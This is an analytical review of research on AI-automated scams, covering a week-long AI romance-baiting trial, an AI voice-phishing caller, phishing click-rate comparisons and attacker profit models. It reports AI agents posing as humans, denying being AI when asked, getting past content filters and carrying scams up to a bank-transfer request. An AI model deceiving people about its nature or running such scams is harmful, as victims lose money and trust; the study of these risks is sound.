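A school bursar who receives an email about a supplier's new bank account may reply with a question. The attacker then has to keep up the pretext in conversation, but nearly all the experiments with emails and text messages stopped before that point. Researchers have started to test language models in longer exchanges. In the main trial comparing an AI with a human, participants trusted the AI more and did what it asked more often. However, only 22 people finished the trial, and the AI and the human made different requests.

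### How a conversation differs from an email

An attacker can check an email for mistakes before sending it, but in a conversation they have to invent details as questions come up. They then have to keep their story consistent, so if they mention a sister, they can't claim to be an only child a few days later.

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so the surrounding software has to store them and supply the text each time. A week of chat may be too long to supply in full. The software then has to condense it, and the model may later contradict any detail that gets lost.

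Timing can also give a false identity away. Answering every text message within a second with a neat paragraph looks mechanical, and so does always answering but never writing first. On the phone, a silence of two or three seconds before each reply sounds odd.

A recipient who suspects an email usually deletes or reports it, which ends the attack. In a conversation, the target may voice the suspicion, which gives the attacker a chance to explain it away. The explanation may itself contain a mistake, so it is hard to predict whether a longer exchange will favour the attacker or the target.

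### What scam workers told researchers

In romance baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months befriending or courting someone by text and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in South-East Asia. Of these, 115 had the job of chatting with victims, most of them because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

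The insiders said that junior workers follow written playbooks to make first contact and build trust, then hand the victim over to senior staff, who get the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on first contact and trust. The paper's summary applies this figure to scam labour in general, which is too broad for data from one division, although 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

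Because of this division of labour, an AI could help a scam without ever asking for money. It could handle the friendly conversation, which contains few signs of fraud, and leave the rest to a person. To test whether content filters would detect such a scam, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues that stopped before any investment, and ran them through three commercial filters. None detected the scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of the dialogues, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment.

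Two of the three filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. The third, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98 per cent of dialogues from tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but only 2 per cent of those from romance-baiting scams.

All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that built trust without a human, but Anthropic has since reported more than 4,700 AI personas that interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The team found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so 34 out of 34 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

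### A week of texting with an AI and a human

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They enrolled 32 people, mainly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a day-by-day plan adapted from scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Ten people dropped out, leaving 22.

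The agent's software summarised each day's chat for use on later days, delayed replies by a few minutes and kept the agent offline at night. The agent still made memory mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, but participants accepted a simple apology for being forgetful. Some participants wondered whether they were talking to an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked outright and was reassured when the agent casually mentioned typing between work projects.

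Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a WIRED article, that only one of the 22 participants worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight. The question was also easier, because participants only had to pick the more machine-like of two partners. Either way, most had seen enough clues to recognise the AI but had had no reason to look for them.

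Before the reveal, participants rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5. The AI averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31. The published p-value of 0.007 implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the AI's lead. The lead was clearest on questions about emotional trust, such as whether participants could confide in the partner. On questions about reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, the lead could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The reliability questions are arguably more relevant to whether someone hands over money.

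Participants also sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI rather than the human. Several called the AI a good listener or pleasant company, and one found the chats "almost addictive".

The AI's lead may reflect attention more than skill. The agent could answer at any waking hour and wrote again after long silences, while the human partners had other work to do. The researchers could have measured how much of the lead came from what the AI wrote by limiting it to as many messages as the human sent. The difference wouldn't matter to a criminal, but it affects how well the AI would do compared with a person who had more time.

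The human partners were a weak comparison group. Greenberg writes that the researchers described the human as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the partners were recruited from a university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would do better because they have months of practice. That is plausible, but workers in scam compounds also handle dozens of chats at once, sometimes in a language they don't speak, which could make them worse company than a university recruit with time to talk.

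### From installing an app to sending money

On the seventh day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless phone app. Gressel and colleagues report that 46 per cent (about 10 people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (about 4 people) for the human. They call the AI's rate significantly higher but report no test of the difference.

Every participant dealt with both partners, so a proper test would use only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. The paper doesn't say how many did, but the totals limit the possibilities. Four people installed the human's app and ten installed the AI's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if all four also installed the AI's app, and about 18 per cent of the time if none of them did. The evidence that the AI won more compliance is therefore somewhere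 between fairly good and weak.

The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. Greenberg reports that the researchers used two apps because the same request from both partners would have made participants suspicious. But the AI's character had mentioned on the fifth day helping a friend to improve the productivity app, so installing it was a favour to someone the participant liked. People may also prefer a productivity app to a puzzle. The researchers could have controlled for any such preference by swapping the apps for half the participants.

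Installing an app resembles a real step in the fraud, since scammers get their victims to sign up to a fake investment platform, but it is a much smaller commitment than sending money. The app was free, and participants could delete it a minute later. Their partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, and a request from someone connected with a university study seems safer than one from a stranger. The trial also left out the next stage of real scams, in which senior staff spend time showing victims invented profits and pressing them to invest more.

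The trial also skipped the stage at which many real targets drop out. Participants had agreed to chat every day, whereas a stranger who receives an unexpected text can ignore it. The 46 per cent figure shows that an AI could get a small favour from people who had already spent a week talking to it, but it isn't an estimate of how many people would lose money.

The trial took place in early 2025, and newer models vary in how readily they keep up a human identity. Gressel and colleagues gave three models from that period a human persona and asked each one 100 times whether it was an AI. None of the replies disclosed that it was. In a later test that Greenberg describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro never disclosed it either. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 disclosed it when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. When the questioner asked without objecting, ChatGPT disclosed it in fewer than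 half of conversations and Claude never did.

Anthropic told Greenberg that Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97 per cent of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, which a criminal could have a person make instead of the model.

### An AI caller and 240 secretaries

A pretext used on the phone may have to work within a couple of minutes. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller for voice phishing, or "vishing". It transcribed the other person's speech, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write a reply and spoke it in a synthetic voice.

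The team recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers asked only for public information. The third asked for one protected item: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the information was fictitious.

The AI got the protected information from 124 of the 240 participants (52 per cent, with an interval of 45 to 58). Figueiredo and colleagues split the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. The success rate fell with each stronger warning. The figures below for the two middle groups come from adding up the failed calls in the paper.

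| Instructions to participants | Gave up protected information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of such information, including passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also, a reminder that phone scammers have attacked the company before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The fall from 77 to 33 per cent is too large to attribute to chance, with an interval of about 27 to 59 points. Adding the reminder about earlier attacks to the examples made no clear difference. The team ran the four groups one after another, without random assignment, so part of the fall could reflect who signed up when, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole fall.

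The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they could not spare staff for hundreds of calls. But the 240 calls that sought protected information averaged 109 seconds, or about seven hours in total, and even a much smaller set of human calls would have given some idea of how the AI compared.

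The role also made it easy to comply, because the participants' job was to help callers, the secrets weren't really theirs, and nobody would suffer if they made a mistake. The 77 per cent rate probably reflects participants trying to do the secretary's job well more than it reflects the AI's persuasiveness. The effect of the warnings is more useful than any single rate, because all four groups played the same role.

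After learning that the callers were AI, 82 per cent of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure, as it may have done in the week of texting. If the figure is accurate, about 197 people recognised the AI but only 116 withheld the protected information, so at least 81 gave it to a system they recognised as AI at some point. That is plausible, because legitimate companies also use automated callers, so a synthetic voice doesn't prove that a call is fraudulent.

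The system's voice and timing often gave it away. In a quarter of calls, its replies took more than 2.1 seconds on average. It also interrupted people when they paused, which was a particular problem when they were spelling out a password. It improvised well in some calls and badly in others. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, the system invented one, and the participant ended the call. In another call, it introduced itself by the participant's name.

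Longer calls succeeded less often. Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average and, judging from the figures, failed ones lasted about 127. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a long call gives people more time to notice something wrong. But reluctance is at least as likely to have made the calls longer, since willing participants answered quickly and doubtful ones asked questions first. So the result doesn't establish that a pretext weakens as a conversation goes on.

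### Recorded calls and simulated victims

The largest recent study included human voices for comparison but did not test live conversation. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults hear a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and say whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5 per cent said they would or might. The rate reached 36 per cent for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress.

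The best AI voices, notably one from the company Sesame, were rated about as highly as human voices, and occasionally slightly higher. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger now is cheap automation rather than "superhuman" persuasion, though they don't rule out such persuasion from future systems.

These results support rough parity between AI and human voices only in recordings, and don't show how either caller would have handled an awkward question. Participants were also presumably imagining the distressed relative, so the 36 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how people would react to a copy of a voice they know.

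Participants in the same study labelled about 70 per cent of the AI voices as AI, but they also took most of the human voices for AI, so they seem to have been suspicious of callers in general. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) also found that people were bad at telling AI voices from human ones, in a test where 22 participants judged eight clips of each. The clips contained only the openings of scam calls and no requests, so the test measured detection, not compliance. The phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues suggests that detection does not always predict compliance.

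Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, had AI agents run romance scams in a synthetic online environment with no human targets. The leading models' safeguards held, and very small models weren't capable enough, but mid-sized open models could run the scams. The agents got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer in 21 of 190 runs, all with open models, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). These results are evidence that some models can carry a scam through to the request, but they don't show that a real person would pay.

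*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested emails, not conversations, on 108 older volunteers. Each received between one and three AI-written emails, and about 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked. The study did not include human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more successful.

### Is the case for AI stronger in conversation than in email?

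So far, the main difference between conversation and email is that conversation has been tested less. The romance-baiting trial gives AI a clearer lead over humans than most of the email experiments do, but it had 22 participants and compared the AI with people who had six hours of training. Some email experiments used human experts, who did as well as the AI in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, and one of whom clearly beat it in the Braunschweig experiment. Experienced scammers might also have matched the AI in the romance-baiting trial's week of texting.

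There is still good reason to expect AI to have a larger advantage in long chats. A skilled person can come up with the one good idea that a spear-phishing email needs, but a friendship by text takes patience and attention every day, which a person has to divide among all their targets. An AI agent can give every target as much attention as the first. The number of messages that participants sent to the AI fits this explanation, though the trial didn't test it.

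The same argument is weaker for a short phone call, where a human caller can also give the target full attention. The AI caller of 2024 was slow and interrupted people. Voice systems have improved since then, but the recorded calls of 2026 can't show whether newer ones respond better when someone hesitates or objects.

A new trial would need a different human baseline to measure uplift. Scam workers already use ChatGPT to draft and translate their messages, so the trial should compare an AI working alone with a person who has that help. The trial would also need many more participants. If the true compliance rates were 46 and 36 per cent, researchers would need about 375 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

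## Why the studies disagree

In some tests AI got fewer than half as many clicks as human authors, and in others it got several times as many. The table lists the main tests with the year each was first published, starting with those that had the strongest human baselines. The ratio is the AI's success rate divided by the human rate, so 2 means the AI succeeded twice as often. A test appears twice if it had two human baselines or results from two companies.

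| Test | Year | Model | People (AI / human) | Human baseline | Outcome | Rates (AI / human) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | about 28 / 28 | Phishing experts | Click | 30% / 69% | 0.43 |
| Czybik and colleagues | 2026 | Small open models | 3,177 / 99 | Phishing expert | Click | 10.4% / 24.2% | 0.43 |
| IBM | 2023 | ChatGPT | over 800 | Phishing specialists | Click | 11% / 14% | 0.79 |
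| Heiding and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 24 | Phishing experts | Click | 54% / 54% | 1.0 |
| Hoxhunt | 2025 | AI agent | 70,000 emails in all | Red team | Click | 2.78% / 2.25% | 1.2 |
| Bethany and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4 | 4,477 / 4,652 | Communications professional | Click | 12.2% / 10.9% | 1.1 |
| Francia and colleagues (text messages) | 2024 | GPT-4 | 25, who judged both | Students | Stated click | 28.0% / 21.3% | 1.3 |
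| Gressel and colleagues | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22, who met both | Recruits with six hours' training | App installed | 46% / 18% | 2.5 |
| Weinz and colleagues (finance) | 2025 | ChatGPT | 589 / 567 | Stock account warning | Click | 21.2% / 2.1% | 10 |
| Weinz and colleagues (manufacturing) | 2025 | ChatGPT | 17,753 / 17,751 | Stock account warning | Click | 2.8% / 5.3% | 0.53 |
| Heiding and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | about 28 / 28 | Old phishing email | Click | 30% / 19% | 1.6 |
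| Czybik and colleagues | 2026 | Small open models | 3,177 / 283 | Reused password email | Click | 10.4% / 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Heiding and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 26 | Reworked spam | Click | 54% / 12% | 4.7 |

AI did anywhere from much worse to slightly better than phishing specialists. It did about as well as the communications professional and better than the novices, though its lead over the students could be due to chance. It usually beat stock phishing emails, by a factor of 1.6 to 10, but did worse than them at the manufacturer.

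### The human opponent

Three of the experiments compared the same AI emails with both an expert's email and a weak human email, so they show how much the choice of human email affects the result. The experts got 3.6 times as many clicks as the weak email in the 2023 Harvard experiment, 4.7 times as many in the 2024 one and 4.9 times as many in Braunschweig. These factors are rough, since the 2024 one depends on just three clicks on the weak email, which was spam. But they suggest that choosing a different human email can change the ratio of AI clicks to human clicks about fourfold. In Braunschweig, the AI got twice as many clicks as the weak email but less than half as many as the expert's.

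Either baseline can be right, depending on what the criminal would do without AI. Most criminals would probably do something between copying spam and hiring an expert, and none of the tests recruited a working criminal to write the human emails.

Few tests have compared AI with people who were also writing to individuals. Czybik and colleagues checked nine earlier studies of AI phishing and classed none as having a human spear-phishing baseline. Their list omits the 2024 Harvard experiment, but the experts in that experiment wrote one email for their whole group of recipients.

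The human authors also had very different amounts of time. IBM's specialists usually spend about 16 hours on an email, while the Braunschweig expert had seven minutes per person. The students had 15 minutes for up to four text messages, or less than four minutes each if they wrote all four. More time presumably helps, but we can't tell from the table how much. The Braunschweig expert beat the AI by a wider margin than IBM's specialists did, perhaps because the Braunschweig models were weak or because IBM's result came from a single pair of emails.

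### One email per author

Suppose a human and an AI are equally good at phishing. Each one's emails get an average click rate of 10 per cent, but some ideas work better than others, so about two thirds of each author's emails have rates between 6 and 14 per cent. A researcher asks each author for one email and sends each email to 1,000 people. The human happens to write one with a 6 per cent click rate, and the AI writes one with a 14 per cent rate.

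The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 11 percentage points, so the researcher rules out chance and announces that AI is more than twice as good at phishing. The data support that conclusion for these two emails, but it is false as a claim about how well their writers phish in general.

Sending the same two emails to more people doesn't help. The variance of an author's measured click rate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

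s²/m + p(1 − p)/n,

where s is the standard deviation of the click rates of the author's emails, m is the number of emails, p is the average click rate and n is the total number of recipients. Extra recipients shrink only the second term. In the invented example, s is 4 points, and the margin of error for the difference between the two authors works out as follows:

| Emails per author | Recipients per author | Margin of error |
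|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±11.4 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | ±11.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±4.4 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

A hundred times as many recipients barely improves the comparison, but 50 emails in place of one cut the margin by almost three quarters.

Real emails may vary even more than these invented ones. The ten simulated emails that Ho and colleagues tested in California had click rates from 1.8 to 30.8 per cent. AI-written emails also vary. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had people rate 35 of them, seven of the ten most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

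IBM, the Harvard team in 2023, and Weinz and colleagues at each company all used one email per author, while Bethany and colleagues used three. Single emails on different topics can easily produce both the tenfold lead at the financial firm and the loss at the manufacturer. The published confidence intervals for such tests are much too narrow if applied to AI and human authors in general.

Using many emails solves only part of the problem if one person writes them all, as in Braunschweig.

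### Clicks, passwords, reports and money

An email that gets more clicks won't necessarily get more passwords. The *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) from Fortra, which sells phishing training, gives a click rate of 5.42 per cent and a password rate of 1.99 per cent, so about 37 per cent of those who clicked also gave a password. In the tests described earlier, the share of clickers who entered data ranged from 23 per cent for a job offer at the US university to 68 per cent for a mailbox message at the Dutch ministry.

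Because the share of clickers who go on to enter a password varies so widely, a test that counts only clicks can rank the less effective email higher. If 12 per cent of recipients click on one email and 23 per cent of those enter a password, the attacker gets passwords from 2.8 per cent of recipients. If only 6 per cent click on another email but 68 per cent of those enter a password, the attacker gets them from 4.1 per cent.

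Ratios in the table also depend on which outcome is measured. At the financial firm that Weinz and colleagues tested, the AI's email got 10 times as many clicks as the account warning but about 6 times as many passwords. At the manufacturer, its ratio was 0.53 for clicks and 0.46 for passwords.

Outcomes can also diverge over time, as they did in a 2026 analysis by Pistachio, another training company. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* announces 2.47 million simulated attacks on 1,288 organisations. The findings come from a smaller set, the 648 organisations with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, describes how three outcomes changed between the six-month and 12-month stages of the training:

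- Clicks fell by 27 per cent.
- Passwords given away fell by 41 per cent.
- Reports to security staff fell by 19 per cent.

The apparent effect depends on the measure. Clicks fell moderately, password submissions fell a lot, and reports also fell. Reports fell less than clicks, so the number of reports per click rose.

These figures don't show what the training achieved, because the groups at six and 12 months overlapped but weren't identical. The average number of tests per user also fell by 20 per cent, from 3.5 at six months to 2.8 at 12 months. If Pistachio counted outcomes per user rather than per test, having fewer tests would explain all of the fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks, but the number of passwords entered per test would still have fallen by about a quarter.

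Click rates also depend on how long researchers count clicks. Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of design staff and 41 per cent of construction staff clicked at least once in a year. These figures are not comparable with the click rate for a single email. Someone with a 3 per cent chance of clicking on each email has a 31 per cent chance of clicking on at least one of 12 (1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31).

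None of the tests in the table measured money lost. The closest was the trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which people installed a free app. We therefore can't convert any of the ratios into a ratio of losses.

### Recruits, warnings and filters

The conditions of a test can raise or lower every click rate, and sometimes they favour one side. The direction is clearer for the rates than for the ratios:

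| Condition | Effect on click rates | Effect on the AI's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits expected targeted emails (Harvard) | Raises them | Probably raises it against spam, unclear against experts |
| Some recruits rarely read their email (Harvard) | Lowers them | Little, if random assignment spread these people evenly |
| Staff knew a test was coming (Braunschweig) | Probably lowers them | Unknown |
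| Filters let the emails through (Braunschweig, US university) | Raises them | Probably lowers it against familiar spam, otherwise unknown |
| Emails came from an internal address (US university) | Raises them | Unknown |
| The human email resembled an earlier test (Braunschweig, manufacturer) | Probably lowers the human rate | Probably raises it |

Filters affect the ratio because they block some kinds of email more than others. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of copied spam but only 10 per cent of newly written emails. The new emails would then get nine times as many clicks per email sent, even if both kinds were equally persuasive once delivered. The Harvard team had to rewrite its spam in 2024 until email programs accepted it, so the ratio of 4.7 compares the AI's emails with spam that could reach the inbox. The original spam would probably have done worse. But the recruits had agreed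 to receive targeted emails, which probably favoured the AI. We don't know which effect was larger.

Click rates also depend on the kind of employee. In Pistachio's data, construction staff were 1.6 times as likely as design staff to click at least once, although the tests were of similar difficulty. A gap of that size between two studies could come entirely from differences in who worked at the organisations. Comparing AI and human emails within one study is therefore safer than comparing the AI rate from one study with the human rate from another.

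### How many people a test needs

Small tests can detect only large differences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two click rates at the usual 95 per cent level, a researcher needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. For true rates of 10 and 12 per cent, this gives

7.84 × (0.090 + 0.106) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800.

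For 12 and 54 per cent, the formula gives only 16 people per group, and methods better suited to small groups give about 20. This is far smaller than the previous answer because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference makes the required group about four times as large.

The 2024 Harvard experiment had enough participants to compare AI-written emails with poor spam, but not with emails written by experts. Even with 800 people per email, IBM's test could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more, and the humans led by 3 points.

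When two groups differ in size, the smaller one limits how precisely they can be compared. The Braunschweig team sent AI spear phishing messages to more than 3,000 people but an expert's messages to only 100. Two groups of about 150 would have given an equally precise comparison. The expert's 14-point lead was still large enough to detect.

Small tests can also exaggerate the gap between authors. With 25 people per group, only a very large observed gap can rule out chance, so when a small test finds a clear winner, the true lead is probably smaller. The formula also allows only for chance in who clicks, not for differences between emails, so a test with one email per author needs more emails as well as more people.

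### The age of the models

None of the tests in the table used a model released after about early 2025, partly because research takes a long time to publish. Heiding and colleagues published the journal version of the 2024 Harvard experiment in June 2026, with the same four click rates as the preprint. The Braunschweig team presented its results in August 2026 but had used small models from 2024 and early 2025. Even the September 2026 preprint by Francia and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Researchers have asked newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, whether they are human, but this doesn't measure how well the models deceive people.

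No published study compares the best current models with human authors at getting clicks. The Braunschweig result is an especially poor guide to their performance because the small models it tested were weak even for their time.

A much better model may not get many more clicks if the click rate is already high. In the 2024 Harvard experiment, 73 per cent of the recruits who showed any activity clicked. Even if all of them had clicked, the rate would have been only 1.4 times as high. With rates this high, it would be hard to tell an AI slightly better than the experts from one that was far better.

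People writing phishing emails in 2026 can use AI, and recipients may have become warier of polished messages from strangers. Extending the trend in the old ratios would not account for either change.

### How 54 against 12 per cent became a Microsoft figure

Many readers will know one of these results as a Microsoft statistic. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives a click rate of 54 per cent for phishing emails automated with AI and 12 per cent for "standard attempts", and calls this a 4.5-fold increase. The report gives no source note for that sentence.

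Two sentences later, Microsoft adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, and it does cite a source for this claim, the preprint of the 2024 Harvard experiment. The reference list entry mentions only the profit estimate, but Heiding and colleagues give both click rates in their abstract, so Microsoft almost certainly took them from there. The figure of 4.5 comes from dividing the rounded percentages, while the underlying counts give 4.7.

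The 54 and 12 per cent click rates come from 52 university recruits, of whom 17 clicked. Readers understandably took the figures for Microsoft's own measurements, because the company states near the start of its report that it screens 5 billion emails a day and that the report covers its fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025 unless otherwise noted. The wording "standard attempts" is also misleading, since it refers to one piece of reworked spam about a workshop. The worst omission is that the human experts' rate was also 54 per cent.

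PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* attributed the result to Microsoft and did not mention Harvard. It noted that most of the report's data came from Microsoft's fiscal year. Its full headline also changed the comparison from "standard attempts" to "human ones".

The security company Adaptive Security made the same change in a blog post, *Spear Phishing Trends 2026* (2026), which gives 12 per cent as the click rate for "human-written messages". That is wrong as a general description, because the experts' message was human-written too. The same sentence gives the time needed to prepare an attack as under five minutes, down from about 16 hours. Those times match IBM's contest, in which the human email got more clicks than the AI's.

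Another page, Adaptive Security's *Spear Phishing in 2026*, credits the 54 per cent to "Harvard Business Review 2024". Members of the Harvard team published an article there that year, but it covered their 2023 experiment and gave 37 per cent for emails that GPT-4 wrote alone.

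## What automation does to the cost of an attack

An AI that gets fewer clicks per email than a human expert can still trick more people for the same money, because its emails cost so little to produce. The Braunschweig and Harvard teams both measured this cost. The Harvard team also estimated an attacker's profit and concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, a claim Microsoft later repeated. That estimate depends heavily on a few assumptions, and under other plausible ones, AI phishing loses money or phishing by a human expert is profitable.

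### What an email costs

In Braunschweig, the AI that Czybik and colleagues built took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to research and write to 4,010 people, or 45 seconds each. Renting such a processor costs about $2 an hour, so the computing cost roughly $100. Web searches added $20, bringing the total to 3 cents per email. The human expert spent seven minutes per person, or nearly 12 hours for 100 emails.

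Heiding and colleagues paid OpenAI and Anthropic about 4 cents in fees per email, including research on the target. Doing the same work by hand took them 34 minutes per email, more than two thirds of it spent on research. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes per email, 92 per cent less time than doing everything by hand. This is a saving in time, although their conclusion presents it as a cut in costs, and it applies only to the emails that people checked.

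Writing the email is the cheapest part of an attack. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave their models social media material they had already collected, and put the cost of generating an email from it at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

An attacker's savings depend on the cost of human labour. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the Braunschweig expert's seven minutes cost $4.03, more than 130 times the cost of an AI email. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as the global average, they cost 26 cents, about nine times the cost of an AI email. In their 2024 article for business readers, Heiding and colleagues wrote that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95 per cent. Even at the global wage, that is true for their own 34 minutes of work, but for the faster Braunschweig expert the saving is 89 per cent.

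### The Harvard profit model

To turn costs into profits, Heiding and colleagues used a simple formula:

profit per message = click rate × chance that a click pays × payoff − labour − fixed cost

In symbols, this is p × q × m − w × t − C, where w is the hourly wage and t is the number of hours spent on each message. Dividing this by t gives the profit per hour of the attacker's work.

In the middle case at US wages, 2.35 per cent of clicks pay, and each one that does brings in $136. A click is therefore worth about $3.20 on average. The AI's click rate was 53.8 per cent, and Heiding and colleagues assume one minute of human time and 5 cents of fixed cost per message:

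0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.58 − $0.05 ≈ $1.09

At 60 messages an hour, that is about $66. For the human expert, they assume 30 minutes per message and a fixed cost of 1 cent:

0.542 × 0.0235 × $136 − $17.28 − $0.01 ≈ −$15.55

The expert can send two such messages an hour, which bring in about $3.40. "Profit" here means this income minus what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. That job would pay $34.55 an hour, so the expert loses about $31 an hour.

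### Changing the assumptions

Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money, so they used conversion rates from marketing, which measure how often people who click through to a company's website go on to buy something. Their low rate was 0.6 per cent, from real estate, and their high rate was 7.9 per cent, from food and drink. At the low rate and US wages, an attacker loses $11 an hour even when using AI.

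A better source is *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of real phishing attacks. It found that at least 7.42 per cent of visitors to phishing pages gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That rate is close to the high marketing figure, and it would raise the AI's profit to about $288 an hour while leaving the expert with a loss of $24. But a small group of campaigns accounted for 89 per cent of the victims, so an ordinary attacker may do far worse than the average. Attackers also may not keep the money from a fraudulent transaction.

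The $136 is uncertain too. It comes from industry estimates, and Heiding and colleagues note that a single attack can bring in anything from almost nothing to millions of dollars. The formula multiplies the payoff by the chance of getting it, so only the average value of a click matters. With the Harvard click rates and US wages, the AI breaks even when a click is worth $1.16, and the expert at $32. On these assumptions about time, the AI keeps its advantage even if the payoff or the chance of getting it is far from the estimate.

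The assumption about the expert's time is harder to defend. Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of work for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email for all 24. If we count those 30 minutes only once, the expert's loss of $31 an hour becomes a profit of $48, a little less than the AI's.

The same problem affects the control email, for which Heiding and colleagues count 15 minutes per recipient. At that rate, sending the same parcel message to 50,000 strangers would take a criminal 12,500 hours. Counting the 15 minutes once turns the control email's loss of $33 an hour into a profit of about $3. Heiding and colleagues are right that a single email won't suit a large and varied audience, but they could allow for that by counting the time to write several versions instead of repeating the work for every recipient.

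The profit from using AI depends just as much on the click rate, which was far lower in Braunschweig, at 10 per cent of the emails sent. (The rate per email sent is the right one here because an attacker also pays for emails that never arrive.) At that rate, each email brings in 32 cents but costs 63 cents, turning a profit of $66 an hour into a loss of $18 an hour.

Most of those 63 cents pay for the one minute of human time. That minute is assumed, not measured, and Heiding and colleagues themselves describe the fully automated process as needing no manual work. Without that minute, each message costs 5 cents and makes a profit of 27 cents, even at the Braunschweig click rate.

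The table shows these results for US wages, with a click worth $3.20.

| Case | Click rate | Human time per message | Profit per message | Profit per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard expert, as published | 54% | 30 min | −$15.55 | −$31 |
| Harvard expert, writing time counted once | 54% | 1.25 min | $1.00 | $48 |
| Braunschweig expert | 24% | 7 min | −$3.27 | −$28 |
| Harvard AI, as published | 54% | 1 min | $1.09 | $66 |
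| AI with Braunschweig click rate | 10% | 1 min | −$0.31 | −$18 |
| AI with Braunschweig click rate, no human time | 10% | 0 | $0.27 | No hours to divide by |

The loss of $18 an hour is also uncertain. Replacing the marketing figure with the one from Oest and colleagues turns the loss into a profit of $23 an hour. At the global wage, the minute costs less than 4 cents, and the AI is profitable in the middle case whether or not that cost is included.

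### Break-even sizes and the "50 times" claim

An attacker also has to build the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, which at a machine-learning engineer's wage of $62 an hour comes to $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker must target 2,832 people to recover this cost if 7.9 per cent of clicks earn money, 9,878 if 2.35 per cent do and 45,860 if 0.6 per cent do.

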